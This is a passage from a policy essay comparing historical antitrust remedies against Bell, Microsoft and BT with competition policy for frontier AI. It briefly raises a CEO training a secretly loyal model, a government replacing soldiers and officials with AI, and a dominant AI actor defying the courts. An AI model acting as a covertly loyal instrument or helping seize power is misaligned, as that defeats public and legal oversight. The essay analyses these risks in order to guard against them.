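Writing a rule in advance can therefore save years of litigation, but only if companies cannot keep getting it postponed. The FCC ordered mobile number portability in 1996 with a deadline of June 1999, and put it off three times. Temporary orders are another way to act quickly. Italy's order against Meta's WhatsApp chatbot ban came about two months after Meta announced the ban. These orders are more likely to be wrong, so they suit measures that an authority can easily reverse.

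### Why some remedies did more than others

Four differences between the cases help explain the results:

| Case | Could the company delay? | Were rivals ready? | Constant supervision? | Was technology already changing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell's free patents | Yes, with the Pentagon's help | Yes, outside telephones | Little | Yes, transistors and computers |
| Bell's break-up | Yes, for nine years | Yes | Some, until 1996 | Yes, digital switches and optical fibre |
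| Microsoft | Yes, in court and through poor documents | Netscape no, some server companies yes | A great deal | Yes, the web and later smartphones |
| British line sharing | Yes, until regulators made access workable | Yes, near large exchanges | A great deal | Yes, broadband was spreading |
| American number portability | Yes, before it began | Yes | Little once it worked | Somewhat |

Bell's best excuse for delay was national security. The Defense Department helped it get the first suit frozen during the Korean War, and the defence secretary later wrote that losing Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". In 1981 the department again pressed for a settlement, but William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, refused to drop the demand for a break-up. An AI developer that the armed forces depended on could expect similar protection. This is another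 reason for a government to buy from several suppliers before it has to confront one of them.

Having rivals ready to compete mattered as much as the remedy itself. About 63% of the extra patents after the Bell break-up came from companies that already held patents, and about half came from companies already working on the same kind of technology. By contrast, Netscape could no longer recover by the time the Microsoft decree began. AI still has several developers near the frontier, so opening the market now would probably do more than opening it after all but one had fallen behind.

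Remedies that changed who could make a decision needed less policing than those that required the dominant company to help its competitors. Once Bell's patents were free, inventors could use them without Bell's cooperation. Microsoft had to write instructions for its rivals and had a strong incentive to write them badly. Britain reduced a similar conflict of interest in 2005, when BT put its local lines in a separate division that had to treat all companies equally. Nardotto and colleagues report no complaints of discrimination from then until they published in 2014.

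All these markets were changing before the remedies began, so new technology probably caused some of the improvement. Good comparison groups reduce this problem but cannot remove it, because a dominant company is often strongest in the technologies that are changing fastest. New technology can also make a remedy more effective. For example, the separated telephone companies could buy digital switches from other manufacturers when they needed to replace old equipment anyway.

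### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

These studies measured prices, speeds, market shares and patents, but not whether a remedy made a political takeover less likely. A company could charge fair prices and face several competitors while its chief executive trained a secretly loyal model. A government could also use a competitive AI industry to replace its soldiers and officials. The research on coups addresses those dangers more directly but contains little about markets.

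The studies also count more invention as a success, but another capable AI developer could bring more accidents, another place to steal weights from, and faster progress towards dangerous abilities. Bell's free patents spread the transistor to anyone who wanted it, and a government might not want a model that can design weapons to spread in the same way.

Bell Labs was perhaps the best industrial laboratory in the world, but a telephone network could not design its own replacement. Bell's patents also expired after 17 years, so competitors could wait and then use the inventions. If AI speeds up AI research, the leader could move further ahead during each year of a lawsuit, and a remedy that would have restored competition when the case began might not be enough by the time it ended. The historical cases provide no way to estimate how large that effect would be.

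Above all, AT&T and Microsoft obeyed the courts. AT&T had about a million employees and powerful friends in government, yet it handed over its local companies on the agreed date. To run the network in defiance of the courts, its leaders would have needed banks, suppliers and their own staff to cooperate. An actor that already dominated advanced AI might need none of them, so enforced competition has to take effect while the dominant company still depends on people who would obey a judge.
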